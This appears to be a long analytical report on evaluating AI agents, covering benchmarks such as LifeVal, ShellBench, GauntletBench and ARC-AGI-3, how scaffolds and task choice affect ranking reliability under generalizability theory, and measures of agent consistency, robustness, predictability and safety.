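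Surveys can capture what people would like to delegate but don't yet. OpenAI used them to build LifeVal, which it announced on 2 November 2026. It started with time-use surveys, in which people record how they spend their days, but some of the biggest items, such as sleeping and eating, were no use for testing an assistant. OpenAI then asked 3,995 demographically representative respondents where they most wanted help, according to IT之家 in *OpenAI 发布 LifeVal 基准*. About 100 users wrote the tasks, the personal background for the model and the marking criteria, as Head Topics reports in *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra scores higher on new everyday task benchmark*. These users had to show they knew what a good answer looked like. For example, someone proposing a financial planning task should have worked with a financial adviser for several years.

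GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 80% on LifeVal overall, against 49.3% for GPT-5.2 from December 2025. On single tasks, it scored 93.1% for finding a kindergarten after a move and 98% for organising volunteers before a flood. The survey gives LifeVal a better claim than most suites to cover what the public wants, though the tasks come from a much smaller and more expert group. A larger problem is that OpenAI used LifeVal to improve its models throughout the year before the announcement, as it said in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI ने लॉन्च किया LifeVal* (2026). The tasks are therefore no longer new to those models, and some of the rise from 49.3% to 80% may not carry over to errands outside the suite. Outsiders can't check this because OpenAI has not published the full task set, the grading code or the margins of error.

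Benchmark designers could also check logs and surveys against each other. Google's ATLAS study sorts 15 million interactions with the company's AI products into groups and maps those unrelated to work onto the activities in the American Time Use Survey. A designer could use such a map to find activities that take up much of people's time but rarely appear in the logs.

### ShellBench: everyday requests in messy folders

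A typical ShellBench task is to pick a restaurant for four people after work. The request is two sentences long and the workspace holds 180 files. A saved web page lists one restaurant as open, but an email from that afternoon says it has closed for a private party. Another restaurant has two branches, and the free table is at the wrong one. One guest can't eat shellfish and another can't eat sesame. The user wants a short note that names the choice, rules out the close alternatives and lists the exact files used to decide on budget and timing.

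Koc and colleagues tested 12 models in five scaffolds, at three levels of reasoning effort, with three attempts at each task. One model did not run in one scaffold, which left 59 combinations of model and scaffold. The tests took place between 7 and 20 November 2026 and produced 53,100 runs. Code grades ten of the 100 tasks, and a language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, grades the other 90 by checking each run against a list of 5 to 13 criteria. GPT-6.1 Sol was also one of the 12 models tested, so it graded its own runs. People who graded a sample of individual criteria agreed with it about 90% of the time.

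A run passes only if it meets every criterion, so small risks of failure add up. An agent with a 95% chance of meeting each of eight independent criteria would pass the whole task only 66% of the time. The table shows averages over scaffolds and effort levels. The last column counts runs that broke at least one safety criterion, such as keeping a private note out of a message.

| Model | Single attempt passes | All three attempts pass | Runs that break a safety criterion |
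|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.5% | 48.8% | 9.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 61.9% | 47.0% | 12.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 61.4% | 45.8% | 9.7% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58.7% | 44.8% | 20.6% |
| Muse Wonder Full | 47.4% | 26.0% | 14.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47.0% | 29.4% | 16.2% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 39.7% | 21.3% | 13.8% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 39.7% | 19.4% | 16.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 37.9% | 18.5% | 16.8% |
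| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 35.4% | 19.4% | 14.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21.1% | 7.5% | 24.4% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.8% | 8.5% | 20.6% |

The choice of scaffold mattered far less on average, with the five scaffold means between 42.9% and 45.2%.

A run can fail even when the model gets the facts right, so the best model's 62.5% pass rate doesn't measure how often it got them right. In the restaurant task, 522 of 531 attempts chose the right place, but only 152 passed. Another 331 failed only because the note didn't name the files behind the decision. These failures are real because the user had asked for those files, but the answers would still have satisfied someone who only wanted a table for four. When Koc and colleagues dropped the criteria about naming sources, GPT-6 Astra's score rose to 70.5%.

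The safety figures also need careful interpretation. Agents broke a safety criterion in 8,340 runs, or 15.7% of the total. In 2,589 of those runs, they met every correctness criterion, so a grader that checked only correctness would have missed the safety failures. Some failures were serious. In one task about freight charges, 40% of the attempts recommended a duplicate or incorrect payment. Other failures were closer to omissions. Among the safety criteria in the 20 tasks intended for public release, agents most often failed one that required a plan for collecting a child from school, and an answer that never mentioned the child also failed it. Koc and colleagues don't present the 15.7% as a measure of harm. It also isn't an estimate of how often agents go wrong in real use, because developers planted phishing emails and out-of-date records in the workspaces, and real folders may contain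 more or fewer of them.

### What three attempts reveal about the tasks

GPT-6 Astra passed 62.5% of single attempts. If it had the same 62.5% chance on every task, pass@3 (at least one success in three attempts) would be 1 − 0.375³, or about 95%, and pass^3 (three successes in three attempts) would be 0.625³, or about 24%. The observed figures were 75.1% for pass@3 and 48.8% for pass^3.

These numbers determine the whole distribution. Let a be the share of cases with exactly two passes and b the share with exactly one. Cases with at least one pass make up 75.1% and cases with three passes make up 48.8%, so a + b = 26.3%. The average pass rate of 62.5% must equal 48.8% + ⅔a + ⅓b. Solving the two equations gives a = 14.8% and b = 11.5%.

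| Passes in three attempts | If every task had a 62.5% chance | GPT-6 Astra on ShellBench |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 24.4% | 48.8% |
| Two | 43.9% | 14.8% |
| One | 26.4% | 11.5% |
| None | 5.3% | 24.9% |

If every task had the same chance of passing, about 70% of tasks would have mixed results across attempts. Only about 26% did, so the failures cluster in particular tasks. Another attempt at the same task has about an 86% chance of passing after one pass, and about a 23% chance after one failure. A user who has seen the agent complete a task once therefore knows much more about its chances on that task than they would from the 62.5% average pass rate, but not much more about its chances on the next task.

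Koc and colleagues calculated these shares separately for each scaffold and effort level, so a cluster may be specific to a task in one scaffold rather than to the task in general. In the restaurant task, GPT-6.1 Sol failed only on source naming in eight of nine attempts with the Codex scaffold, but in one of nine with OpenClaw. Some of the variation between attempts may also come from the grader, which judged each run only once, as Koc (2026) points out in *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks*. Random grading errors would make the agent look less consistent than it is, while a criterion that the grader misreads every time would make it look more consistent.

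Clustering also explains why adding new tasks to a suite improves precision more than repeating existing ones. These figures imply that scores vary widely between tasks. Even with endless repeats of each task, 100 randomly drawn tasks would leave an uncertainty of up to about 7.5 percentage points either way in the average for the wider pool. Using 400 tasks would halve that uncertainty. Comparisons between two models are more precise because both face the same hard tasks.

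### Software that agents rarely see

Agents are most likely to do well with common requests and popular applications. Vysotskyi and colleagues released GauntletBench in June 2026 to test whether agents' skill extends further. It has 20 tasks in each of five web applications that other benchmarks seldom cover: a video editor, a workflow builder, a 3D modeller, a flight analyser and a circuit designer. The best agent completed 19.1% of the tasks, while people without expert training completed over 80%.

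The human result rules out the simplest explanation for the low scores, that the tasks are impossible or badly described, but it doesn't show why the agents failed. GauntletBench uses less familiar applications than ordinary web benchmarks, and its tasks depend heavily on vision, including following events over time and reasoning about objects in three dimensions. An agent that is bad at either adapting to new software or interpreting what it sees would get a low score, even if it did the other well. Separating the two causes would take visual tasks in familiar software, or tasks in unfamiliar software that require little vision. *Workflow-GYM* is a benchmark of 300 long tasks in more than 50 specialised professional tools. The strongest models completed around 30% of them, and the failures could likewise be due to the tasks' length, their specialisation, or both.

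### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 goes furthest in making its environments unfamiliar. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that runs reasoning tests for AI, released it in March 2026 as a set of 135 small games. Each is played on a 64-by-64 grid, and the player is not told the rules, the goal or the controls. *Schema* (2026) reports that 25 games are public, 55 are for tests run by the organisers, and 55 are for a competition. Keeping most of the games private makes it harder to fit an agent to the test.

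The score depends on whether the agent finishes and how many actions it needs. If people need h actions for a level and the agent needs a, the level earns (h/a)², up to a cap. An agent that needs twice as many actions as people earns 25%, and one that needs five times as many earns 4%. Later levels count more toward the score. An agent that scores 10% could therefore have completed every game, but with many more actions than people need.

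As of March, people had solved every game in ARC-AGI-3, but no leading model had reached 1%. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.37%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. Scores since then have come from two set-ups. The standard one gives every model the same plain interface, while the adapted one uses features that a model's own developer provides for long tasks.

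| Model | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (March 2026) | 0.37% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 79% | – |

The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 come from The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, and those for GPT-6 Astra from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The 100% figure is from Faisal (2026), *ARC Prize 2026*. The other two November scores are from Zvi Mowshowitz's reviews of the two models, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

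Sources differ on the human baseline. The Decoder described it in March as the second-best of ten first-time players, the technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) uses the upper median, and ARC Prize described it in September as the median among players who completed the level. Switching from the second-best player to the median would increase scores, but not by enough to explain the rise. If the median player needed twice as many actions as the second-best, the 0.37% score from March would become about 1.5%.

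ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public without selecting them for skill at puzzles. In the adapted set-up, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The baseline excludes players who gave up on a level, so on this measure the model beat the typical successful player.

### When the interface causes the failure

The gap between the two columns is the clearest evidence that a low score in a new environment may be a poor measure of ability. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the standard set-up discarded the model's reasoning after every action. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised older material, the same model's score rose from 7.8% to 38.3%. By the time of GPT-6 Astra, the standard set-up let a model carry forward notes of its own choosing, but the difference was still large. At low reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% with the standard set-up and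 98.0% with the adapted one, on the same hidden set of games.

The model could work out unfamiliar rules as long as it was able to remember what it had learned, but someone who saw only the 17.5% might have concluded that it couldn't.

A better score from a different scaffold isn't always a sign of hidden ability, though. In a test with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game with a scaffold hand-built for it, and 0% on an unfamiliar game. Much of the skill was in the scaffold. François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, rules out software that contains knowledge of the benchmark, but accepts general settings available to every customer if testers report them along with the cost. That distinction seems right for prediction too, because a company that deploys the model can switch on the same general settings but won't have a scaffold hand-built for a situation nobody foresaw.

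Sources agree less about what held the early models back. The Decoder took the 97.1% result as a sign that perception was not the main obstacle. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition: Perception, Not Planning, Governs ARC-AGI-3* (2026) attributes the difficulty to turning a grid of numbers into a picture of objects. The Duke result is weak evidence against that view, because a scaffold made for one game can handle much of the perception for the model.

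A tester can check whether the interface is causing a low score by keeping the tasks fixed and changing the interface. If the score jumps, the interface largely explains the first result. If several reasonable interfaces all give low scores while people succeed, a lack of ability becomes the better explanation. GauntletBench's 19.1% comes with a human comparison, but testers would also need to try other interfaces before treating the score as a limit on what the agents can do.

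It would also need newer models. The best ARC-AGI-3 score on the standard set-up rose from under 1% to 79% in about eight months, so a result from June may already be out of date. ARC Prize doesn't treat its benchmark as a stand-in for the real world. The games have fixed rules and definite endings, so an agent could master all of them without being tested on something like a customer who changes their story halfway through.

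<!-- Editor's note: General Agent Evaluation (ICML 2026) is left out. The research tool marked its full text "not to be used", and it is unclear whether that also covers the abstract. If it does not, a paragraph on it belongs after the one on EnvTraverse. -->

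## How far a ranking depends on the scaffold and the tasks

Suppose the airline consults a public leaderboard, which ranks models by their benchmark scores, to find a better model for its refund agent. The organisers tested the models with their own scaffolds and tasks, while the airline will use a different scaffold and receive different requests. The same model scored very differently in ARC-AGI-3's two set-ups, but a scaffold that added ten points to every model's score would not change the airline's choice. The ranking misleads the airline only if the new scaffold or tasks help some models more than others.

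### Splitting a score into its sources

Schools and universities have a similar problem with exams. A student's essay mark depends on the student, but also on the topic, the examiner and how well the topic happens to suit the student. Cronbach, Gleser and colleagues (1972), in *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements*, set out a method for separating these influences, known as generalizability theory. It divides the variance of the scores (their average squared distance from the mean) into a part for each source and each combination of sources. For agents, the parts look like this:

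| Source of variation | Example | Can it change the ranking? |
|---|---|---|
| Model | One model does better on nearly everything | This is what the ranking should show |
| Task | Rebooking a family is hard for every model | No |
| Scaffold | Better error messages help every model equally | No |
| Task and scaffold | A calculator makes fare tasks easier for every model | No |
| Model and task | One model is good at refunds, another at rebooking | Yes |
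| Model and scaffold | One model works better from screenshots, another from page text | Yes |
| Everything else | A lucky run | Yes |

The three "no" entries hold only if every model attempts the same tasks in the same scaffolds.

Under the theory, a test has a separate reliability for each claim based on it. *Medical education assessment*, an overview for teachers of medicine, distinguishes students' ranking from their marks. A hard exam lowers everyone's mark without changing the ranking, so difficulty counts as error only for the marks. Similarly, the airline needs a reliable ranking to choose between two models, but a reliable score to check that an agent handles at least 95% of refunds correctly.

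### The runs behind the estimates

Applying the theory to agents requires results for many models in several scaffolds, which were rare until recently. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) built common software for running agents on nine benchmarks in web browsing, programming, science and customer service. Their 21,730 runs with nine models cost about $40,000. Earlier researchers had tested four or more of these models in one shared scaffold on only two of the nine benchmarks.

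In these results, the better scaffold seemed to depend on the model. On Online Mind2Web, a set of tasks on live websites, Claude models did better with the Browser-Use scaffold, while OpenAI models did better with SeeAct, which works from screenshots. Scaffolds made for a particular benchmark beat a general-purpose one in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard (reproducing published research) and 11 of 12 on SWE-bench Verified Mini (repairing software).

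*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analyses a later, larger version of this leaderboard, with 54 models and 13 scaffolds. It counts each reasoning-effort setting of a model as a separate model. Including a second collection of hard tasks, the Harbor Index, its data cover 30,859 runs on 22 benchmarks.

The data have large gaps, since each of the nine leaderboard benchmarks has only two or three scaffolds and 11 of the 13 scaffolds appear on only one benchmark each. Kapoor and colleagues also excluded one τ-bench scaffold because the sample conversations it gave the model included actual test tasks. Hardy and colleagues still list that scaffold among their three, so their τ-bench estimates may be inaccurate.

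### More tasks or more scaffolds

Let M be the variance between models, MT the variance from combinations of model and task, MS the variance from combinations of model and scaffold, and R the remaining variance. If every model attempts t tasks in each of s scaffolds, the reliability of the model ranking is:

reliability = M / [M + MT/t + MS/s + R/(t × s)]

Adding tasks shrinks MT/t and R/(t × s), but only adding scaffolds shrinks MS/s. As the number of tasks grows, the formula approaches M / (M + MS/s), and it cannot exceed that value unless scaffolds are added too.

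Hardy and colleagues measure the variances in log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A rise of 1 on this scale takes a model from a 50% success rate to 73%. Their statistical model fixes R at π²/3, or 3.29. If M is 1, MT is 1 and MS is 0.5, the reliability with 50 tasks and two scaffolds is 1 / (1 + 0.02 + 0.25 + 0.033), or 0.77. The table compares this with other designs. Its last column shows how often a randomly chosen pair of models would be ranked correctly, assuming that abilities and errors both follow bell curves.

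| Tasks | Scaffolds | Runs per model | Reliability | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 0.63 | 79% |
| 50 | 2 | 100 | 0.77 | 84% |
| Endless | 2 | Endless | 0.80 | 85% |
| 25 | 4 | 100 | 0.83 | 87% |
| 50 | 4 | 200 | 0.86 | 88% |

With 50 tasks and two scaffolds, the choice of scaffolds accounts for 0.25 of the 0.303 error variance, so even an unlimited number of tasks would raise reliability by only 0.03. Using 25 tasks and four scaffolds would raise it more, with the same 100 runs per model.

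### Reliable for systems, less so for models

The formula above treats scaffold effects as a nuisance, which makes sense for someone who wants to know how good the model is in general. Someone who will deploy a particular model in a particular scaffold cares about the complete system, and then the scaffold's contribution is part of what the test should measure. Hardy and colleagues calculated both reliabilities for the nine benchmarks:

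| Benchmark | Complete systems | Models | Models, with endless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard (reproducing research) | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| ScienceAgentBench (data analysis) | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| τ-bench Airline (customer service) | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini (software repair) | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| USACO (programming contests) | 0.99 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
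| GAIA (general assistance) | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| AssistantBench (web research) | 0.94 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Online Mind2Web (live websites) | 0.97 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Under the bell-curve assumption, a ranking with a reliability of 0.94 puts about 92% of pairs in the right order. With a reliability of 0.15, the share is only about 63%, not much better than the 50% expected by chance. If the airline adopts a complete system from the leaderboard, it can expect the system's rank to hold on similar tasks. The lower figures apply if it takes only the model and uses its own scaffold.

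Adding more tasks from the same benchmark would raise the reliability of a model ranking by at most 0.10. The gain would be largest on τ-bench and almost zero on Online Mind2Web.

The individual figures are rough, because two or three scaffolds give little information about how scaffolds vary. Hardy and colleagues also estimated how closely two randomly chosen scaffolds would agree on the standing of the same models on the same tasks, where 1 means full agreement. The estimate is 0.15 for Online Mind2Web (95% interval 0.004 to 0.58) and 0.85 for CORE-Bench Hard (0.63 to 0.95). The two benchmarks therefore probably differ, but the Online Mind2Web figure could be several times too low. SciCode's high figure needs caution for another reason, which is that every model solves less than a tenth of its tasks, and small differences between such low success rates look large in log-odds.

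The reliabilities also depend on which models are in the ranking. If all the models are about equally good, M is small and even an excellent benchmark can't rank them reliably. A benchmark that ranked the models of 2025 well may therefore be unreliable for newer models whose abilities are closer together.

These figures describe the reliability of the ranking, and the scores themselves are less reliable. A reliable score must change little when the tasks are easier or harder, or the scaffolds better or worse, so both kinds of variance count as error. If task difficulty has a variance of 5 and average scaffold quality a variance of 0.5, reliability in the worked case with 50 tasks and two scaffolds is 0.77 for the ranking but about 0.60 for the scores. In the real data, Hardy and colleagues found score reliability near zero for several benchmarks and concluded that none of the nine supports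 reliable absolute scores. An agent that completes 60% of a benchmark's tasks may therefore be correctly ranked above one that completes 50%, but the airline shouldn't expect it to complete 60% of real requests.

### Spreading the tasks over more benchmarks

A leaderboard with several benchmarks usually supports the broader claim that one model is better than another across different kinds of work. The choice of benchmarks is then another source of error, because some models are especially good at web tasks and others at programming. Hardy and colleagues project that spreading a fixed number of tasks over all nine benchmarks raises the reliability of this broader ranking from about 0.44 to 0.75. The share of model pairs ranked in the right order would rise from about 73% to 83%.

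Their estimated variances, which explain most of the gain, are about 0.61 between models, 0.27 for combinations of model and benchmark, 0.13 for combinations of model and scaffold, and 0.30 for combinations of all three. With one scaffold and plenty of tasks, a single benchmark gives a reliability of 0.61 / (0.61 + 0.27 + 0.13 + 0.30), or about 0.46. Using nine benchmarks divides the 0.27 and the 0.30 by nine, which raises the reliability to about 0.76. Most of the remaining error is the 0.13 for model and scaffold, which more benchmarks can't reduce. Running everything in a second scaffold would raise the reliability to about 0.84.

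Spreading tasks out can also save money. The full set of runs costs over $47,000, while running about 14 tasks per benchmark would cost $8,144 and still give a projected reliability of about 0.71. Hardy and colleagues drew 15 tasks per benchmark at random 500 times, and the top model was the same as in the full data in 83% of the draws. With 30 tasks per benchmark, that rose to 99%. A small test can therefore reproduce the large test's ranking, though both rankings could be wrong for some other setting.

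The choice of benchmarks still matters. CORE-Bench Hard separates the models best, and removing it lowered the overall reliability more than removing any other benchmark. Testing on a wide range of benchmarks also helps only when the claim being tested is broad. An airline that wants an agent for refunds would learn more from refund tasks in its own scaffold than from programming contests.

### Four benchmarks left out of the estimates

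All these projections come from a statistical model fitted to the leaderboard, so Hardy and colleagues checked the model's results against four outside benchmarks: BFCL v4 (calls to software functions), Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work), SWE-bench Verified and τ²-bench. The leaderboard included benchmarks related to the last two, so they removed each related benchmark before making the comparison.

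One analysis ranked models from the leaderboard data in two ways, by plain average score and by estimated ability after accounting for tasks, scaffolds and benchmarks. It compared each ranking with outside benchmarks using Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average τ was 0.79 for estimated ability and 0.46 for plain average score. This means that ranking by estimated ability matched the outside benchmarks' order on roughly 89% of pairs, compared with 73% for ranking by plain average.

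The estimated abilities predicted the order of models better than the plain averages on all four benchmarks, but few models had results to compare. Only six had τ²-bench results, and of the 15 pairs they form, the estimated abilities ordered 14 correctly and the plain averages 10. The difference isn't statistically clear on any single benchmark. The test supports adjusting for the scaffold when ranking models, but it checks the rankings only against other benchmarks, so it doesn't show that either ranking predicts success in real use.

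### A safety score with five models behind it

Developers and regulators might also want to rank models by safety. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested six models on questions about social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's stated opinion) and needless refusal. Each model answered directly and through three simple scaffolds. The first let the model reason and call small tools, the second had another copy of the model criticise the answer, and the third, map-reduce, split the question into parts, answered them in separate calls and merged the replies. The analysis covers 60,112 scored responses.

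On average, the first two scaffolds each lowered the share of safe answers by 0.8 percentage points, while map-reduce lowered it by 7.3. Map-reduce often dropped the answer options when it split a multiple-choice question, so the separate calls received a different kind of question. Some of the 7.3-point drop may therefore reflect a change in what the test measured rather than in how safely the model behaved.

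Gringras also estimated how reliably a combined score over the four benchmarks would rank models by safety if the scaffolds and benchmarks changed. The estimate was 0.25, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.88. At 0, the combined score would order pairs of models no better than a coin toss, and at 0.88 it would order about 89% of them correctly. The interval is too wide to show whether such a score is useless or very good. Gringras concludes that the result can't justify approving or rejecting a model based on that score.

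The interval is wide because the calculation used only five models. Gemini 3 Pro had no valid sycophancy results, so Gringras left it out. More answers from the same five would barely narrow the interval, since the uncertainty is about how much models in general differ. The estimate also depends on the data and method. It is 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark, 0.37 with a method that can include the sixth model, and 0 on the data before some faulty records were removed.

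The largest share of the variance, about 59%, came from combinations of model and benchmark. Models that did well on one kind of safety did less well on another, which is a reason to report the benchmarks separately regardless of the true reliability.

### How averages can agree while rankings change

The type of scaffold explained only 0.5% of the variation in Gringras's safety results. But on the sycophancy questions, the map-reduce scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's share of safe answers by 16.8 percentage points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Because these changes went in opposite directions, they average to a rise of one point, which is far from the change in either model.

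ShellBench, the benchmark of everyday requests, shows the same pattern in work with files and tools. Its five scaffolds had nearly equal average scores, but the best models changed places from one to another, as these single-attempt pass rates from Koc and colleagues show:

| Model | OpenClaw | Pi | Hermes | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.4% | 65.3% | 64.7% | 64.7% | 55.4% |
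| Claude Fable 5.2 | 60.0% | 61.0% | 65.3% | 60.0% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 63.0% | 62.6% | 64.7% | 63.6% | 53.2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 60.0% | 54.6% | 61.1% | 63.7% | 54.1% |
| Average of 11 models | 45.2% | 45.2% | 45.1% | 45.0% | 42.9% |

GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.2 by 4.3 points in Pi and trails it by 7.6 in Claude Code. GPT-6.1 Sol comes first in OpenClaw and last of the four in Claude Code. These shifts are hard to see in the averages because several weaker models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, did best in Claude Code, and their gains offset much of the leaders' losses.

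Averaging over models shows whether a scaffold raises scores across models, but an effect that is the same for every model can't change their ranking. In ShellBench, this shared effect accounts for 0.36% of the variation in scores, while effects specific to particular combinations of model and scaffold (plus some random noise) account for 4.0%. Differences between models account for the other 95.7%, largely because the weakest model passes under 20% of attempts and the strongest over 60%.

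The scaffold's effect can also be confined to one model. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) compares three models in three scaffolds on 642 programming tasks, and the scaffold explains 0.3% of the variation in outcomes. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 scored almost the same in all three scaffolds, but Inkling scored 5.8 to 7.5 points lower in Pi than in the other two. A tester who had tried only GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 would have seen almost no effect from the scaffold.

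Rankings probably vary less across ShellBench's scaffolds than across those on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, because all five of ShellBench's are general products, whereas the leaderboard mostly compares a general scaffold with one made for the benchmark. Applying generalizability theory to Koc and colleagues' scores, with the 100 tasks held fixed, still gives uneven reliability for rankings from a single scaffold. It is about 0.95 for all 11 models, about 0.73 for the top five, and zero for the top three, whose averages are closer together than one would expect from the differences between scaffolds alone. Someone choosing among those three would need results from the scaffold they plan to use, or could decide on price, since a run with GPT-6.1 Sol costs about $0.19 and one with GPT-6 Astra about $1.10.

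## Repeating a task and changing its details

Once the airline has settled on a model and a scaffold, it can keep both fixed and repeat or change the task. It can send the same refund request five times, reword it, rename the fields in the booking database, or make the database time out. When only one thing changes between two sets of runs, any difference in success beyond chance must come from that change.

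| What the tester changes | In the refund case | What a difference in results shows |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The same request, five times | The agent varies by itself |
| Wording | "pls cancel, booked by mistake" | Phrasing affects the agent |
| Format | `reservation_id` becomes `reservationId` | Labels or layout affect the agent |
| Tool faults | The database times out | The agent doesn't fully recover from faults |

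Every test that changes a task's details also needs repeated runs of the original task, to show how much results vary when nothing changes. If an agent passes a task in four out of five runs with the original wording and three out of five with a new one, chance alone can easily explain the difference.

### Four treatments for 15 models

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) applied all four treatments to 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. The researchers used two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench, each with a single scaffold. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. The researchers kept 26 airline tasks from τ-bench and dropped 24 in which others had found errors.

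Each agent attempted every task five times, with the randomness setting at zero for the models that allow it. Results still vary at that setting, partly because a server groups requests differently when it is busy, which can cause tiny rounding differences that change which word the model picks. Agents at ordinary settings may be less consistent than these results suggest.

For the rewording test, GPT-4o wrote five versions of each task in the style of hurried users, with typos and abbreviations. A drop in success shows an effect of wording only if the meaning stays the same, which is hard to guarantee. In one sample from a more heavily reworded set, a traveller's "3 checked bags" becomes "a few bags". The new version still gives the total as three but omits the word "checked", so an agent that books no checked luggage is responding to a different request.

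The format test changed `flight_number` to `flightNumber` and 14:00 to 2:00 PM. Software translated the agent's tool calls back to the original names, so the database worked as before. In the fault test, tool calls failed at random, mostly with timeouts, server errors and notices that the agent had sent too many requests.

### The twelve measures

| Dimension | Measures |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome on reruns; same mix of actions; same order of actions; similar cost and time |
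| Robustness | Success under tool faults, changed formats and rewording, each relative to normal success |
| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination and Brier score of the agent's stated confidence |
| Safety | Share of runs without a rule violation; severity of the violations |

To calculate outcome consistency, testers find p, the share of runs in which the agent passes a task. They score the task as (2p − 1)² and average the scores over all tasks.

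| p | (2p − 1)² | Chance that two runs have the same outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 68% |
| 1 | 1 | 100% |

An agent that fails every run also scores 1, so a high score doesn't show skill. With only five runs, the measure scores unsteady agents too high. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task would score about 0.2 on average, because five attempts can't split evenly and sometimes all go the same way. An earlier formula had a worse fault, since it gave zero to every task with mixed results. Readers noticed this, and Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard, explains the correction.

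Princeton University's *Methodology* describes two more measures, which compare the agent's actions across successful runs. Suppose the agent looks up the customer, looks up the reservation and then cancels it in one run, but does the two look-ups in reverse order in another. The first measure compares the mix of actions, which is identical here, so the score is 1. For the second, which compares their order, the tester counts the additions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one sequence into the other, divides by the length of the longer sequence, and subtracts the result from 1. This example takes two replacements in a sequence of three actions, so the score is 0.33.

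Robustness is the success rate under the changed conditions divided by the normal success rate, capped at 1. An agent that drops from 80% to 68% scores 0.85. The comparison uses averages, so an agent that fails five tasks it used to pass and passes five it used to fail still scores 1.

For predictability, the agent rates its confidence from 0 to 100 after each task. A well-calibrated agent succeeds on about 80% of the tasks where it reports 80% confidence. Discrimination is the chance that a success received a higher rating than a failure. The Brier score, in the form used here, is 1 minus the average squared gap between the confidence and the result, counting a pass as 1 and a failure as 0.

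A language model checks the record of each run for safety violations, such as a skipped identity check or a refund of the wrong amount. The safety score is 1 minus the product of the share of runs with a violation and the average severity of those violations, which ranges from 0.25 to 1. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of the overall reliability score so that good results elsewhere can't hide rare disasters. But the safety score can hide them too, since an agent that does serious damage in one run out of 100 still scores 0.99.

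Overall reliability is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, with the Brier score standing for predictability.

### More accurate, only slightly more reliable

Over two years of releases, success rates rose considerably while overall reliability rose only a little. It improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. These are the agents with the highest and lowest overall scores on Princeton University's tracker:

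| | Most reliable agent | Least reliable agent |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 74.6% | 16.7% |
| Consistency | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Predictability | 0.84 | 0.43 |
| Robustness | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Overall reliability | 0.87 | 0.69 |

Predictability accounts for over three quarters of the gap between the two, and it depends partly on accuracy. An agent that always reports 100% confidence gets a Brier score equal to its success rate, so it appears more predictable whenever it becomes more capable. Robustness was already near 1 for the weakest agent, so it had little room to improve. How far reliability lags behind accuracy therefore depends partly on how one builds the overall score.

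The separate measures are firmer evidence. The three most accurate agents on the tracker succeed on 79% to 80% of tasks and have Brier scores of 0.80 or 0.81, on a scale where higher is better. Each would have scored at least 0.83 by reporting its own average success rate every time. Someone deciding which results to check would need to recalibrate the agents' confidence ratings before they were any better than that fixed number.

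In *New Paper*, an article about the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan add that progress in reliability is not necessarily slow just because it lags behind gains in accuracy. If the trend continued in a straight line, agents would reach full reliability in about three years. The researchers doubt that it will, because they expect each tenfold cut in unreliability to be as hard as the one before.

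### Tool faults and rewording

The tracker's 15 agents have average robustness scores of 0.97 for tool faults, 0.95 for changed formats and 0.86 for rewording. Rewording was the most damaging change for 13 of the 15. The losses were larger on GAIA than on τ-bench, where most of the leading models coped well. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an airline request has a narrow set of valid tool calls however the customer phrases it, while a slightly different reading of an open question can lead to a completely different web search.

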